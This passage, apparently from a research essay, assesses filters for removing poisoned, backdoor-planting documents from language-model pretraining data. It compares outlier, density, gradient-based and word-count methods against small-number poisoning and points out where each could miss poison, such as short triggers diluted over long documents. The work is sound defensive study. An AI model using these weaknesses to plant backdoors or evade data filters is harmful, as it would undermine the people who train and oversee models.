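- The defender treats the whole corpus as one group. Image filters work class by class, which raises the poison rate within the group. Pretraining text has no classes, but a defender could sort it by topic. This would help if all the poison fell into one topic, but Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents began with ordinary text from a varied collection.
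- Each document has one representation. A trigger takes up only a few tokens, so averaging over a long document could shrink the gap further.
- The filter relies on the direction of greatest variation. Evening out the clean variation first, or checking more directions, lowers the requirement by an amount that depends on the data.
- The gap doesn't widen as the corpus grows. Larger models might represent a trigger more distinctly, but nobody has measured this.

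Filters based on local density may scale better. A poisoned document in a random batch of 1,024 is almost certainly the only one in it, whether the corpus has a million documents or a hundred million, so its outlier score should depend little on the size of the corpus. The number of false alarms would grow in proportion to the corpus, but they would remain a small share of the training text. A filter that flagged 0.25% of clean documents, as Huang and colleagues' did when it caught 95% of the patch poison, would delete 250,000 out of 100 million. But their poison rate was 40 times higher than 250 in 100 million, and web text may contain many more natural outliers than captioned pictures do.

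Nobody appears to have run this kind of filter on a language model's pretraining corpus. The largest dataset Huang and colleagues tested on was CC12M, with roughly 12 million pictures. Souly and colleagues call for defences that "work at scale even for constant-number poisoned samples".

Published filters for language models mostly deal with fine-tuning sets, which are much smaller than pretraining corpora. *GradSentry* (2026) judges examples by their gradients, which takes a backward pass as well as a forward one, so filtering would use about as much compute as a full epoch of training. That is practical for a fine-tuning set but would double the compute needed for pretraining. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compute features without a neural network. They represent each response by the words it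 contains, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and find that poisoned responses form compact clusters because the attacker wants similar outputs. Counting words takes little enough compute to be practical for almost any corpus. It wouldn't group the random gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents, which share few words with one another, but a simple check of text quality would probably find them.
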